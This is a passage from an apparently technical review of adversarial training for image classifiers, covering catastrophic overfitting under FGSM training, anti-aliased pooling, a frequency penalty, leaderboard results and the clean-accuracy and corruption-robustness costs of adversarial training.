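The 40-point gain on ResNet-9 is different because the plain network's training failed. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 0.00% over five runs, so essentially every run ended with no robustness to that attack. This looks like catastrophic overfitting, in which networks trained with FGSM lose their robustness to stronger attacks.

FGSM training makes this possible because it checks the loss at only one point in the ball around each image. Let *t* be the fraction of the full FGSM step, and suppose the loss along that step is

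$$L(t)=L_0+4h\,t(1-t).$$

The loss rises at first, so FGSM moves in this direction. At the end of the step (*t* = 1), the loss is back at its starting value *L*₀, and training has nothing to correct. Halfway along, the loss is higher by *h*, which may be enough to change the network's answer. PGD with steps a quarter as long would reach that point after two steps. FGSM with half the budget would reach it in one, so a network that does worse at 4/255 than at 8/255 under FGSM has probably overfitted in this way. Training can lower the FGSM loss either by flattening the loss around the image or by bending it like this, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

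ResNet-9 is unusual because catastrophic overfitting normally shows up under PGD, but it didn't here. The choice of epoch may have contributed, because keeping the one with the best PGD accuracy favours epochs in which PGD doesn't reveal the failure. The scores for each of AutoAttack's four component attacks would help show what went wrong.

The ResNet-9 result doesn't show that adversarial training needs a natively robust network, because there are other ways to prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks (2025)* tested N-FGSM, which adds random noise to each image before the FGSM step. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.68% with N-FGSM training and 23.78% with ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, accuracy with N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while adding a regulariser designed to prevent catastrophic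 overfitting gave 3.46% and PGD training gave 4.13%. A fairer test of the frequency penalty would compare it with a plain ResNet-9 trained with N-FGSM, and the gain would probably be much smaller than 40 points.

### ASAP with FGSM training

Grabinski and colleagues tested whether ASAP, their pooling method that removes aliasing and softens the frequency cut-off, also prevents catastrophic overfitting, which earlier work had linked to aliasing in downsampling layers. They trained each network three times on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD, also at 8/255, with standard deviations.

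| Network | Standard pooling | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88 | 32.23 ± 0.68 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35 | 29.69 ± 11.81 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35 | 33.15 ± 0.19 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The large standard deviations suggest that some runs failed. ResNet-18's figures are consistent with two runs at about 32% and one near zero, and Wide-ResNet-50-2's with two at about 35% and one near zero. If so, ASAP's advantage over the successful runs is only about one percentage point for ResNet-18 and three for Wide-ResNet-50-2, and its main benefit would be that training fails less often. One Wide-ResNet-50-2 run with FLC pooling apparently failed partially, so removing aliasing doesn't always prevent failure.

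These results need checking with AutoAttack, because PGD did not detect ResNet-9's failure at all. They also show that a method's effect on native robustness does not reliably predict its value in adversarial training. FLC pooling slightly lowered the AutoAttack score of the naturally trained ResNet-20, but it seems to make FGSM training more reliable.

### The ImageNet result

On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on single-step PGD attacks at 4/255. Adding the penalty raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget from 22.33% to 24.32%, and its clean accuracy from 56.85% to 58.09%. Each figure comes from one run, so chance could explain part of the differences.

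The gain is more credible because, with weight decomposition and the penalty on the first third of the layers, all four penalty strengths beat the plain network, with AutoAttack scores between 23.33% and 24.32%. Penalising every layer lowered the score to 19.94%, and signal decomposition with the penalty scored 22.25%, about the same as the plain network. Choosing the settings carefully therefore seems to add one or two points. Adversarial training adds much more, since Lukasik and colleagues' naturally trained ImageNet networks scored 0% even at 1/255.

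### Why the budgets must match

The penalised EfficientNet-B0 scored 53.50% under AutoAttack at 1/255 after natural training and 36.76% at 8/255 after adversarial training. The lower score doesn't show that adversarial training reduced robustness, because the budgets differ. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 1/255 must be between 36.76% and its clean accuracy of 68.89%. That range includes 53.50%, so these figures alone don't establish which network is more robust at 1/255.

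As a rough estimate, if accuracy falls in a straight line from 68.89% to 36.76% as the budget grows, it would be about 65% at 1/255, or somewhat lower if the curve is steeper at the start. By the same method, the penalised ResNet-20 would have about 68% accuracy at 1/255 after adversarial training, compared with 29.14% after natural training. Adversarial training probably helps both networks at this small budget, and ResNet-20 far more. Running AutoAttack at 1/255 on the adversarially trained networks would measure these accuracies directly.

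The best adversarially trained models are much more robust than these small networks. Bunzel (2026) compiled RobustBench's results in *VanillaBench* and found that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. The leading models all use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training.

| Dataset | Leading network | Clean | AutoAttack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 8/255 |
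| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.80 | 62.12 | 4/255 |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword (2026)* instead ranks another WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, possibly because it uses an older copy of the leaderboard. Leaderboards can also miss strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale (2024)* reports beating the previous ImageNet record for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 points with ViT-g, a large transformer trained on the DataComp-1B dataset.

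The CIFAR-10 leader must have at least 75.28% accuracy at 1/255, almost 22 points more than the best network with the frequency penalty. But the leader is also far larger, so the training method doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Does the training attack become in-distribution?

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training becomes in-domain for the network, while other attacks remain out-of-domain. For FGSM this is roughly true if "in-domain" refers to how the images are generated. The weights barely change in the last training steps, so FGSM attacks on the finished network are generated by nearly the same process as the last training images. The plain ResNet-9 seems to fit the idea, with 60.27% accuracy on FGSM training images and 0% under AutoAttack.

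However, a model can still resist attacks from outside its training distribution. ResNet-20 was also trained only on FGSM images, yet it kept 36.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training is meant to protect the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image, so where it succeeds, attacks that never appeared in training fail too. Robustness to these unseen attacks depends on how much of the ball the training protects, and FGSM training may protect only a small part of it.

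Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks protects much less against attacks in other norms, because an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can change a few pixels far more than an ℓ∞ budget allows. *Auto-ART (2026)* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard. This presumably means that accuracy falls by that much when the attacker can choose the most damaging of several norms.

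The network's design can narrow the gap. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ attacks and replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a stack of convolutions. This improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that the networks had not trained on. It is a better example than ResNet-9 of design complementing adversarial training, because the new layers help against the attacks that adversarial training protects against least.

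### Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

An attack can also start from an image outside the training distribution. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They used PGD at 8/255, the same kind of attack and the same budget as in its training, but started from kinds of images it hadn't been trained on. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave a specific label, chosen at random from those other than its original answer.

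| Starting images | Mean confidence before attack | Success, random label (%) | Success, least likely label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 0.75 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 87.9 | 7.1 |

For a naturally trained network of the same design, the attack's success rate approached 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Adversarial training therefore protected much better against attacks starting from CIFAR-10 images than against those starting from most other images. Training on an attack evidently doesn't make it in-domain for every starting image.

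But unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the differences. MNIST digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet they were the hardest images to attack. The network's confidence may explain some of the pattern, because an answer with only a small lead over the alternatives is easier to change. The network was initially least confident on Gaussian noise, and attacks targeting random labels succeeded most often there. But when the target was the network's least likely label, noise was barely easier to attack than CIFAR-10 images.

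These success rates also don't measure errors in the usual sense, because no CIFAR-10 label is correct for Gaussian noise and the attack replaces one wrong answer with another. The attacks matter more for a system that is supposed to reject unfamiliar images, because successful ones raised the network's mean confidence on noise from 0.52 to 0.86. In a separate test on a naturally trained network, the ODIN detector missed 74.4% of attacked VOC12 photographs at 8/255 and 97.4% at 16/255.

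Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a small number of attacked unfamiliar images to training made networks more robust, even on image collections left out of that training, so robustness can extend beyond the training distribution. They used large perturbation budgets and no frequency penalty, so it remains open whether native robustness at 1/255 extends to unfamiliar images.

### What the extra robustness costs

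Adversarial training takes longer than standard training and lowers clean accuracy. It also makes many networks less tolerant of ordinary image damage. Grabinski and colleagues cite a seven- to fifteenfold increase in training time for most methods, and about a twentyfold increase when a large set of generated images is added. FGSM training roughly doubles the computation because it needs only one extra gradient per batch. A native method that keeps FGSM training from failing can make the extra computation of PGD unnecessary. On ResNet-20, weight decomposition adds almost nothing to the training time per batch, FLC pooling adds about a fifth, and signal decomposition doubles it.

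To estimate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the other two hardly change. The ordinary networks also used different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

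The networks that Lukasik and colleagues trained give a more direct comparison. Adversarial training lowered the penalised ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 90.54% to 73.01%. Its accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C fell by 7.41 points to 66.73%, while the plain ResNet-20 lost only 0.97 points. This erased the lead of about six points that the penalty had given ResNet-20 on those images. The penalised EfficientNet-B0 lost even more, 8.80 points, but stayed well ahead of the adversarially trained version without the penalty. The penalised ResNet-9 lost 2.32 points and kept a lead of 1.34.
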